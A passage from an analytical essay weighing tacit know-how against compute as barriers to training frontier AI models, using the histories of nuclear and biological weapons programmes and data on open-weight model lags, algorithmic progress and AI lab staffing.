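None of these countries built a bomb faster than the Americans did, which is surprising if a good description is most of what a country needs. However, they all also had to produce nuclear material, a huge industrial job, and nobody knows how long the design work would have taken without it. The countries also differed in urgency and resources. The two authors therefore refuse to conclude that designing a bomb takes any particular number of years. It is similarly hard to judge a country's AI engineers if the country spent most of the time waiting for chips.

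America's second weapons laboratory, Livermore, is a cleaner case. It opened in 1952 with access to nuclear material and Los Alamos's documents, but bad relations between the two laboratories made it hard for them to work together in person. Livermore's first two test bombs failed in 1953, and it had no success until 1955. Dennis uses the case in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, to show how little documents help well-trained people who have never built a weapon. That conclusion is probably too strong, because Livermore had chosen to try a new design, and the foreign programmes, with far less access to American documents, all seem to have succeeded at their first test. AI developers also have to choose between a new design and a proven one.

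Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge is a "show slower" and doesn't stop a state. It leads to more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. Pakistan, for example, reportedly received bomb blueprints and enough material for two bombs from China in 1982, but they don't seem to have sped up its program much.

His other examples suggest that some states get stuck. Libya tried to buy a complete production system from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used it. Iraq was better placed, with plenty of money, many trained scientists and great success in buying foreign equipment, but it still had no bomb in 1991, after some fifteen years of work. An Israeli air raid in 1981 was partly to blame, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that Iraq was short of skilled people. The weapons record supports the claim that missing know-how slows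 states without stopping them, but mainly for states that are already good at large engineering projects.

Carrigan found that the successful states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian nuclear programmes, and then brought them home. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory. A government can plan that far ahead and find students whom foreign laboratories will accept, which is much harder for a small group.

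### Management and secrecy in biological weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes, puts even more weight on organisation. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argued that having the right information and experts doesn't guarantee success. Success also depends on how leaders divide up the work and manage people, and on whether the surroundings let staff learn from one another. In a book with the same main title (2015), she concluded that biological weapons programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they spent.

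The book compares programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa with that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholars' reviews, highlights much of its evidence on continuity and trust. The American programme was repeatedly reorganised. Both superpowers had long delays and repeated failures when they moved work to new places or teams. Rigid planning and political interference led some Soviet staff to focus on following procedures, or even to fake results. Iraq and South Africa chose people for their loyalty, and fear distorted decisions about research.

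Secrecy made all of this worse by raising costs and keeping people from sharing what they knew. This is the best support in this literature for the claim about criminal groups, but it also applies to states. A government that hid an AI project from its own universities and companies would lose some of the advantages on which the argument relies.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who took part in the roundtable, objects that the book never defines success, so a reader can't tell what the barriers prevented. The Soviet programme disappointed its military sponsors but was still extremely dangerous, and the South African one arguably did the limited job it had been given. Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its management was so bad. He suggests that it was so large and fragmented that scientists could avoid some of Moscow's interference, while Iraqi scientists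 couldn't avoid their government's.

His point about success matters for AI because a group that falls well short of the frontier may still train a model good enough for its purposes.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the most useful case for judging small groups, because it had money and science graduates. It attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, but its attempts at biological weapons failed.

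In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, Aum had the same organisational faults as the secret state programmes, but those faults did more damage because Aum had no state support. The group moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji because of security worries, and lost know-how in the move. A government can usually let its scientists stay in one place.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) drew on interviews with key members of the cult, some of them on death row. At the study's launch, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, offered a simpler explanation: biological work needs a "hands-on feel", whereas someone with the right training can do the chemical work by following instructions (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The same leaders, working in the same secrecy, failed with biological weapons but killed people with chemical ones, so bad management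 can't be the whole explanation. A criminal group's chances of training a model will therefore depend on how much of the work is like following instructions. On the evidence from training teams, restarting a broken run has become much more like following instructions, but tracing a fault that gives no error message has not.

Aum is also a single case. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats the case as valuable partly because there are so few others. A doomsday cult is probably a poor guide to a criminal business that hires for ability.

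Criminals can learn from practitioners if they can gain access to them. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites reports that people linked to drug cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training. That training can't explain most of the cartels' progress, since cartel drone attacks in Mexico had already risen from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Still, one person can learn to fly a drone and teach others at home, but couldn't bring back a whole team's knowledge of a computing cluster that way.

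### Three physicists and a library

The best evidence against the argument comes from Livermore itself. In 1964 American officials wanted to know whether a small country could design a nuclear weapon without secret information. The laboratory asked three young physicists with doctorates to design one, choosing them because they knew nothing about weapons. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), they started in the university library, where they found a lot of useful material that the United States had released to promote civilian nuclear power.

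This was the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown last country to get the bomb. The physicists submitted a design after three years of part-time work. A weapons designer later told them that a bomb built from it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. Nautilus concludes that the limiting factor was nuclear material, not scientific know-how.

The experiment shows that a few capable newcomers can recover a great deal of explicit knowledge from public sources, but nobody built the bomb. The British and Soviets had most of their trouble after the general design was clear, when they had to make the parts and get them to work together. The three physicists also had help that a real small group would lack. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers worked out the result and sent it back, which must have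 saved the physicists from some bad ideas.

The nearest equivalent in AI would be a detailed training plan. Three good engineers could probably write a credible one today, since developers such as DeepSeek publish most of the settings. The plan would be better still if experts at a leading company told them how each proposed test run would turn out. Even then, it would not show whether the three could keep the real run going or notice if it went wrong without obvious signs.

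MacKenzie and Spinardi had accepted part of the objection in advance. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they wrote that their research did not rule out that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly. They thought South Africa had done this to some extent.

They also qualified their boldest claim, that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. If nobody designed or built one for about two generations, the last people with the skills would die and their successors would have to reinvent the weapons. But the successors would know it could be done, and civilian nuclear power would have kept some of the skills alive. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, along with changes to its materials, its institutions and what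 the weapons mean to people. AI know-how is even less likely to die out, because companies and universities use most of it every day for ordinary purposes.

### How far training a model resembles building a weapon

Much of the tacit knowledge in weapons work concerned physical objects. Materials varied from batch to batch, and workers learned to fill gaps in the specifications. Code has no such variation, so MacKenzie and Spinardi's research gives no reason to expect trouble in passing on code, settings or weights. It also can't show how much AI training know-how lies outside those files. Training teams' records are better evidence for that.

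Scholars of weapons disagree on whether new tools reduce the need for skill. George Mason University (2024) summarises Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that new technologies, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve. Dennis describes a technique for copying DNA that once depended on one technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory. Later, laboratories could buy a machine to do this and learn to use it.

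The weapons cases are more useful as evidence of why teams matter. Planners kept underestimating how many people they would need because the problems required so many different trades. Frontier training also requires several specialities, but only evidence from AI can show how large the team has to be, and the number may be falling. Hugging Face guesses that two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, and there is nothing comparable in the history of the bomb programmes.

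Delay matters more in AI than it did for nuclear weapons, because a state that took five years to copy the bomb still had the weapon it wanted, while a model that takes five years to copy is no longer at the frontier. If open-weight models trail the frontier by up to a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a state that worked at the pace of the Soviet or British bomb programmes would finish at least three years after an equally good model became free to download. For a state that wants a frontier model, a delay that long is hardly different from failure. The United States and China can avoid it by working with companies that already have the know-how. Other states would have to acquire the know-how quickly, and the weapons programmes provide no evidence that they can.

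The evidence on small groups comes almost entirely from Aum, which had to hide, so it is very weak evidence about lawful start-ups and university teams. A criminal group is more like Aum, but it could pose as a start-up, an option Aum's weapons scientists lacked, because training a model is a normal business and a cluster looks much the same whatever the model is for.

Practice is also cheaper and safer in AI than in nuclear weapons design, at least on a small scale. Nuclear tests were rare and expensive, and they destroyed the instruments closest to the explosion. Designers thought a prediction was pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured force. People training a model can watch it throughout, and if something breaks, they can try again the next day. A small team can gain a lot of experience this way without hurting anyone or attracting attention.

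Large runs are much more like bomb tests. The 54 days of Llama 3's training that Meta documented took about 21 million chip-hours, if all 16,384 chips ran throughout. That would be enough for nearly 14,000 one-day runs on 64 chips, but even that many small runs would teach a team little about keeping a large cluster running. So small groups lack some experience that they could get only with more compute. If they had the chips, they could start learning from their first failed run, so some researchers conclude that compute is the barrier that matters.

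## The view that know-how is a weak barrier and computing power decides

On this view, know-how spreads so quickly among people who build models for a living that a lack of it can't hold a competent developer back for long. A company can learn a rival's trick from a paper, a rumour or a new employee, but it can't get another 100,000 chips that way. People who hold this view accept that training is hard, but they think that an organisation rich enough to buy the compute can also find people who know how to use it, and that one without the compute will fall behind whatever its staff know.

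### What a tenfold gap in compute means

Epoch AI makes the case by asking how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. In 2025, for example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined. A follower could invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation). But each of these closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. A new method that makes everyone's training three times as efficient leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

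Epoch AI doubts that followers can invent faster than the leaders. Testing ideas takes compute, and some methods save more compute at larger scale, so they are worth more to labs with more chips. The leaders also pay better, with a junior research scientist earning roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute.

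Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep improving during that time. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models. Epoch AI concludes that efficiency matters but probably can't make up for having ten times less compute, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models might.

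This is a good argument about who will lead, but it doesn't show that know-how is easy to get. The reasoning is that a follower given the know-how at once would still be behind, which would hold even if the know-how actually took ten years to learn. Showing that know-how is a weak barrier would require separate evidence about how much it affects results and how fast newcomers acquire it.

### How much of a model's performance compute explains

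The most systematic attempt to separate compute from know-how is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted this equation:

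logit(score) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The period effect captures progress that all developers share, and the developer effect captures whatever makes one company's models consistently better than others trained with the same compute. A developer effect of ν is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(ν/β). With β at 0.789, Microsoft's effect of 1.407 means it got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer did, while DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 means it got only 2.3 times as much.

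Some companies do seem to have private know-how that makes their training more efficient, but it matters much less for the best models. Compute accounts for 77% of the performance of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last. Training compute rose about 5,000-fold between those two models, far more than any company's advantage in efficiency. Know-how matters more for reaching a modest level of performance with little compute. Among major developers, the compute needed for a fixed low score fell 50-fold, and methods private to one company contributed about as much to this as shared ones.

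There are several reasons to think these figures understate how much know-how matters at the frontier. One is that they start from Llama 2, which was not really the frontier of its time, since GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and was clearly better. On Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 took about 26 times as much compute as this dataset lists for Llama 2, so the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be about 190-fold. Compute would probably still matter more than know-how, but by a smaller margin.

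Mertens and colleagues also measure compute in a way that includes the know-how for running a large cluster, although compute and know-how are supposed to be competing explanations. They multiply a model's parameters by the number of tokens it trained on, and then by six, so they count only the calculations that went into the finished model. When Meta's engineers raised effective training time on 100,000 chips from 44% to 80%, they nearly doubled the training they got from the same hardware. Under this measure, that gain would appear as more compute, not more skill.

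The data also include only finished, released models, so an organisation that bought the chips but never got a usable model doesn't appear. If every frontier developer knows how to spot a failing run, that knowledge can't explain any difference between them, however hard it was to acquire. Mertens and colleagues also had to rely on rough outside estimates of compute for some closed models, and they left out reasoning models.

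Individual cases show how far compute and performance can come apart. Epoch AI publishes a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks into one score, alongside estimates of training compute:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

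The first two compute figures are speculative, and the scores are too close to rank the models confidently. Still, xAI seems to have used more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI for a model that was no better. Six months later, Moonshot matched xAI's model with about a ninetieth of its compute, perhaps with some help from distillation. These figures cover only the training of the models, so they don't show whether OpenAI used more compute on experiments. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever has the most chips wins.

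### What insiders know

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates the value of companies' private information in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). He imagines choosing between access to everything a frontier company's employees learn and a crystal ball that shows him what he would otherwise find out some months later. He guesses that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead. Company staff he asked had a similar median view, though he is unsure and would like someone to do a proper survey.

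Shlegeris's 2.5-month figure weighs information by how much it would help him make AI go well, so it doesn't measure how far behind outsiders are in training models. He gives the most weight to how companies train models to behave safely and how they deal with problems, and the least to algorithms and architecture. A secret that halved the cost of a training run might be worth billions of dollars to a rival but nothing to him. He mentions that developers of open models still hide their data mixtures, but he doesn't think this is very important. By contrast, Hugging Face's engineers, who were trying to train a good model, ranked data above almost everything else.

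He is also an unusually well-connected outsider who hears rumours from researchers at several companies, so the gap would be larger for most people. A crystal ball would give him information but not practice.

Shlegeris's doubts about secret sauce bear more directly on training. He doesn't think companies have much of it, mainly because open-weight models aren't far behind despite having less compute and worse data. He can name only a few big secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI knew how best to balance a model's size against the amount of data before Google DeepMind published the answer, and OpenAI knew how to train models to reason. But he weakens his main reason by adding in a footnote that open-weight developers probably used a lot of distillation, so their algorithms are further behind than their models' performance suggests.

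### How quickly rivals reproduced reasoning models

Reasoning models are the best test of how long a major secret lasts. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, but didn't publish the method. Epoch AI notes that several other developers had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is very rough. It also repeats a word-of-mouth report that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks.

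The method looks like an algorithmic insight. If it had depended mainly on tacit knowledge, rivals would have needed to hire its developers or spend years working it out themselves, and no one has reported that they did either.

The dates can also support a less optimistic reading. According to Shlegeris, OpenAI had the beginnings of o1 by November 2023 and kept it secret for ten months. Counting from then, DeepSeek was about fourteen months behind, not four. Nobody else released such a model during those ten months, although Google and Anthropic had the compute and some of the best researchers in the world. Rivals learned from the announcement that the idea worked, as happened with the helium-neon laser, and then knew where to spend their effort. Knowing this helps followers a great deal but doesn't help anyone trying to get ahead.

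The rivals also already had most of what they needed. DeepSeek added reasoning to its own strong base model, using a team and a cluster that had just trained that model. A group without a base model would have learned from the announcement what to aim for, but little about how to achieve it.

In one earlier case, a small team did build its own version of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's 2020 breakthrough in predicting the shapes of proteins. The team, a group of academics, knew only the program's general design, yet built RoseTTAFold within seven months of learning about it. They trained it for four weeks on 64 chips. Epoch AI estimates from a published chart that RoseTTAFold scored about 80%, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. So a small lawful team with the right expertise can reproduce much of a breakthrough from limited information if it can afford the compute. A frontier language model takes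 far more compute, along with skills that training on 64 chips doesn't require.

### Students and other newcomers

Another sign of weak barriers would be companies doing well with inexperienced staff. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) compared technical jobs on the careers pages of six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba) with those at four leading American developers as of 23 June 2026. The minimum work experience required averaged 1.6 years at the Chinese companies and 5.5 years at the American ones.

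Much of that gap comes from postings that don't say how many years of experience they require. The 1.6-year average counts campus-recruitment jobs, which make up nearly a fifth of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles, as requiring none. Among postings that state a figure, the average is 3.4 years for the Chinese companies and 5.5 for the American ones. Some of the remaining difference may have little to do with the work. China's government promotes campus recruitment as the main way for graduates to find jobs, whereas American companies could run into legal trouble by recruiting in the same way. Still, the Chinese companies seem happy to hire people with little experience. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, says his company hires for ability, not experience.

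Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has trained open models, visited most of the leading Chinese developers in spring 2026. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports that students made up a large proportion of the core contributors at every lab he visited. He thinks students have an advantage in some ways, because they bring few assumptions about what should work and don't mind dull tasks that improve the final model. He says OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships.

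Another visitor on the same trip writes in the newsletter Interconnected (2026) that the interns are mostly doctoral students in their mid-twenties. They stay for one or two years and get the same access to data, compute and internal systems as full-time employees. Most had not studied abroad.

This is strong evidence that an individual, unlike the bomb designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed, doesn't need a decade of practice to be useful. It is much weaker evidence that a team can do without experience, because a job posting leaves out the colleagues who will train the new hire. Z.ai has released models since 2021, according to an assessment of one of them by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models. A student who joins such a company can ask a colleague why the loss curve looks odd. One or two years with full access to a working cluster is close to an ideal apprenticeship,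 whereas the laser builders mostly managed with a few visits and telephone calls. Lambert says that newcomers have to absorb a huge amount of context from their company's technical systems as well as from published research. They are quickly acquiring communal tacit knowledge at a company that has plenty of it.

The people he met complained most about chips. Every developer felt held back by a shortage of Nvidia chips and would have bought more if it could. This fits the compute view well, though people who already have the know-how would naturally notice what they lack. The developers had also found ways around some missing expertise. American companies reportedly pay more than $10 million each for some reinforcement learning environments. The Chinese developers had a low opinion of the environments their own suppliers offered, so their researchers spent a lot of time building them in-house.

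### Delivery apps and phones

Some of the newcomers are whole companies. Wu and colleagues point out that Meituan, best known in China for delivering food, has trained a reasoning model with 560 billion parameters. Xiaomi, which makes phones and other consumer electronics, has gone further. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, listed Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro alongside models from DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI as leading models that the new model had overtaken.

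Chinese developers moved far faster than any of the bomb programmes. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Lambert wrote that some began work on large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many companies took just six months to get roughly level with the best open models.

Missing know-how didn't stop Meituan or Xiaomi, but both could get it locally. They could study DeepSeek's published design and download its weights, and they were trying to match the best open models, which were behind the best closed ones. They already employed thousands of engineers who knew how to run large computer systems, and they could hire people who had done the work before. Lambert heard that researchers often move between Chinese developers, and in Beijing he found competing companies a short walk or taxi ride apart. According to Wu and colleagues, 93% of the Chinese postings that give a location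 list Beijing, Shanghai or Hangzhou.

There is no comparable list of American delivery companies with their own large models. Lambert says that similar American companies buy the service from someone else, so a lack of know-how does not explain the difference.

Rich companies can also fall behind. Meta had more compute than almost anyone and had written the most detailed public account of a large training run, yet its Llama team fell behind. Lambert repeats heavy rumours that the team collapsed because people fought over whose ideas would go into the model. This resembles a problem in the weapons programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied. Meta has since returned to the leading group, so the setback was temporary, but more chips would not have prevented it.

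### What the lag of open-weight models measures

People who argue that the barriers are weak most often cite the lag between closed and open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts this lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on a benchmark index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, with no better open model available, the lag had grown to 93 days.

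Other tests give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag in the same field at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier. A reasonable summary is a lag of three to eight months, shorter than the six months to a year that Zhang cites.

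The lag in performance could understate or overstate the lag in know-how. Distillation makes followers look better than their methods are, and leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka points out. But most open-weight developers have much less compute than the leaders, so part of the lag is due to chips rather than know-how.

If compute decided almost everything, developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute should be a long way behind, but they are only a few months behind. Either compute matters less than its advocates think, or followers gain a great deal from distillation and published research, or they are very good at using the compute they have. Amazon's result is also hard to explain by compute alone. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, and its Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December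 2026, but Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier. Moonshot, a start-up that surely has far fewer chips, did much better. Amazon may have put most of its chips to other uses, but that would mean willingness and skill matter as well as access to chips.

### A low barrier for whom

Followers still run many experiments of their own, and the cost of these roughly indicates how much they have left to learn. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI's 2024 spending with figures that MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of each company's released models.

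| Company | Research and development compute, one year | Share spent on final runs | Left for experiments and other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers can skip experiments, but it falls to about 12% when the company's video models are excluded. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu warn that estimates for three companies, with wide margins of error, are too little evidence to decide the question. The last column also includes synthetic data and unreleased models.

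In dollars, Z.ai spent about 4% as much as OpenAI on experiments and other work, and MiniMax spent about 2%. Their models were not as good as OpenAI's, so these sums did not buy equal knowledge. But they suggest that a follower can learn enough to stay within several months of the frontier for $100 million to $200 million a year in compute, plus salaries. Xiaomi and many governments could easily pay that, but ten people with a few million dollars could not.

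The short lag is therefore good evidence that know-how is a low barrier for large, well-staffed companies such as Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, which are small only compared with Google. It is almost no evidence about small groups, because they can't afford the chips to test their know-how.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from two countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. On the compute view, a state outside those two could join the leaders if it bought enough chips. But Meituan and Xiaomi bought theirs in cities where many people had already trained large models, and most governments that might buy that many chips have no such people nearby.

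## The view that know-how also holds back most states

A lack of experienced engineers nearby would matter less if a government could learn everything it needed from published work. Some writers think it can't, because the leading companies now keep their best methods secret. Others think the larger problem is that most states lack the companies, researchers and computing power from which a frontier developer could grow. On either view, a lack of know-how would hold back most governments as well as small groups. A leak would give a government the missing methods, but it would do little for a country with no engineers to use them.

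### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the argument about secret methods in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He thought companies had to protect "algorithmic secrets", the key technical breakthroughs behind the most advanced models, years before they had to protect the models' weights.

He estimated that each year's methods needed about a third as much compute as the previous year's for the same result. Companies used to publish these improvements, which he thought was why so many of them had fairly good models by 2024. But the leading companies had stopped publishing, and universities were contributing little. If American companies could keep their secrets, he expected them to end up years ahead, an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He guessed that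 American export controls on chips raised Chinese developers' compute costs perhaps threefold. He also expected developers to run out of useful internet text, after which anyone without the leaders' newest methods, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, would be stuck however many chips they had.

Aschenbrenner was right that reinforcement learning would matter a great deal, and OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 three months later. But rivals had their own reasoning models within months, and no group of American companies has pulled years ahead. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were three to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2026. In cybersecurity, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the lag had been shrinking, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected the gap between open and closed models to widen.

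His forecast of a long lead, however, assumed that companies would keep their secrets. He also predicted that, without better security, they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, and he thought such leaks were probably China's most likely way to stay competitive. A short lag would therefore fit his view if the secrets got out. It would also be expected if Chinese developers could work out most methods for themselves, and the lag alone isn't enough to tell which happened. Inventions that Chinese developers have published, such as Moonshot AI's MuonClip, suggest that at least some of the progress is their own.

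### What a lag in methods costs

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely quoted estimate of how fast methods improve. It uses more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation relating each model's error to its size, training data quantity and release date. The compute needed for a fixed result halved about every eight months, a gain of almost threefold a year. That gain includes the effect of better data as well as better algorithms.

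If the compute needed for a given result halves every h months, a developer whose methods are L months behind the leader's needs 2^(L/h) times as much compute. If h is 8, a one-year lag multiplies the compute by 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and a two-year lag by 2^3, or 8. If a leader's training run cost $300 million, a developer two years behind would need to spend $2.4 billion to match it, which is too much for most governments except the richest.

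The answer depends heavily on the rate, and other estimates vary enormously. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the original study with Besiroglu, now gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year and considers anything from 2 to 50 plausible. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives a higher figure. It tracks the least compute that any model has used to match a level of capability that earlier models had reached. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of successive years and found a gain of only 1.57 times a year.

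| Rate of progress | Extra compute if one year behind | Extra compute if two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small models | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end of range | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end of range | 6.3 times | 40 times |
| Epoch AI, later best guess | 10 times | 100 times |
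| MIRI, catching up | 60 times | 3,600 times |

At the rates near the bottom of the table, no amount of money would make up for two years without new methods. But the highest rates may partly reflect distillation. Epoch AI cites an early example in which a small model kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. A follower that can train on a leader's outputs saves compute this way without knowing the leader's methods.

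None of these figures shows how much of the progress is secret. Ho admits that his original study assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. So the calculation gives the effect of missing everything the field learned in a year, including what it published. A government whose engineers read the papers would miss much less. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress alone cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024.

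They also found large differences within companies. After allowing for compute, developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Some of this gap must come from differences in purpose, since a model built for mathematics may do badly on a general test. But evidently even a developer with valuable secrets can't count on producing an efficient model every time.

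### Gains that appear mainly at large scale

The lag calculation also assumes that a new method saves everyone the same proportion of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations and measuring the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations cut the compute needed by less than half. Including outside estimates for improvements the paper didn't test, such as better data, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold, while Ho and colleagues' rate implies about 22,000-fold over the same period.

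Two changes whose benefits grow with scale seem to explain most of the difference. The first is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a factor of 352. The second is Chinchilla, a 2022 correction to how developers balance a model's size against its amount of training data, which contributed a factor of 3.7. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted contributed a combined factor of 2.6. The total gain is the product of these factors, about 3,360-fold, and the two big changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

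The largest models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the factor of 352 is a long extrapolation. Epoch AI warns against relying too heavily on a single paper whose results are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out everything developed since 2023, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. Some gains may depend on scale even more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They counted mixture-of-experts designs as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that estimate a 7-fold or 20-fold saving in larger models, which still rises with scale.

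If gains depend on scale, the leaders' methods would help a group with few chips much less. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better methods might reduce the compute needed only 20-fold, which is less than hardware improved over the same time. Such a group would also struggle to discover the next important method, because that method might look unimpressive in a small test. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by researchers at the University of Chicago, found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

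Know-how is less of a barrier for a state that can afford the compute. Forethought argues that large runs make good methods easier to recognise, so researchers with enough chips need less judgement to find what works. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. Both of the big changes are also public. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Google DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022. Anyone with enough chips could therefore use the largest known gains up to 2023, which weakens the claim that secret methods keep states out.

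Patel and Han give a reason to think that know-how does more than save compute. In their small models, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. But they doubt that saving compute was the recipes' main value. Much of the work on model design kept larger runs from breaking down, for example by stopping the numbers inside the network from growing out of control. A developer without this knowledge couldn't make up for it by paying eight times as much, because the extra chips would be running a model that failed to train, as in Argonne's failed 80-billion-parameter run.

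### States without an AI industry

In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to get a licence before offering its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) ask whether other countries could protect themselves from such decisions by training their own frontier models. They conclude that this is out of reach for states that start with little or no AI capability.

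Proponents of this view base much of their case on cost. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a government that found the money once would soon have to find several times as much. Proponents also say that most states don't have enough of the researchers they need and can't hire enough of them, and that money alone doesn't buy the know-how that leading companies have built up.

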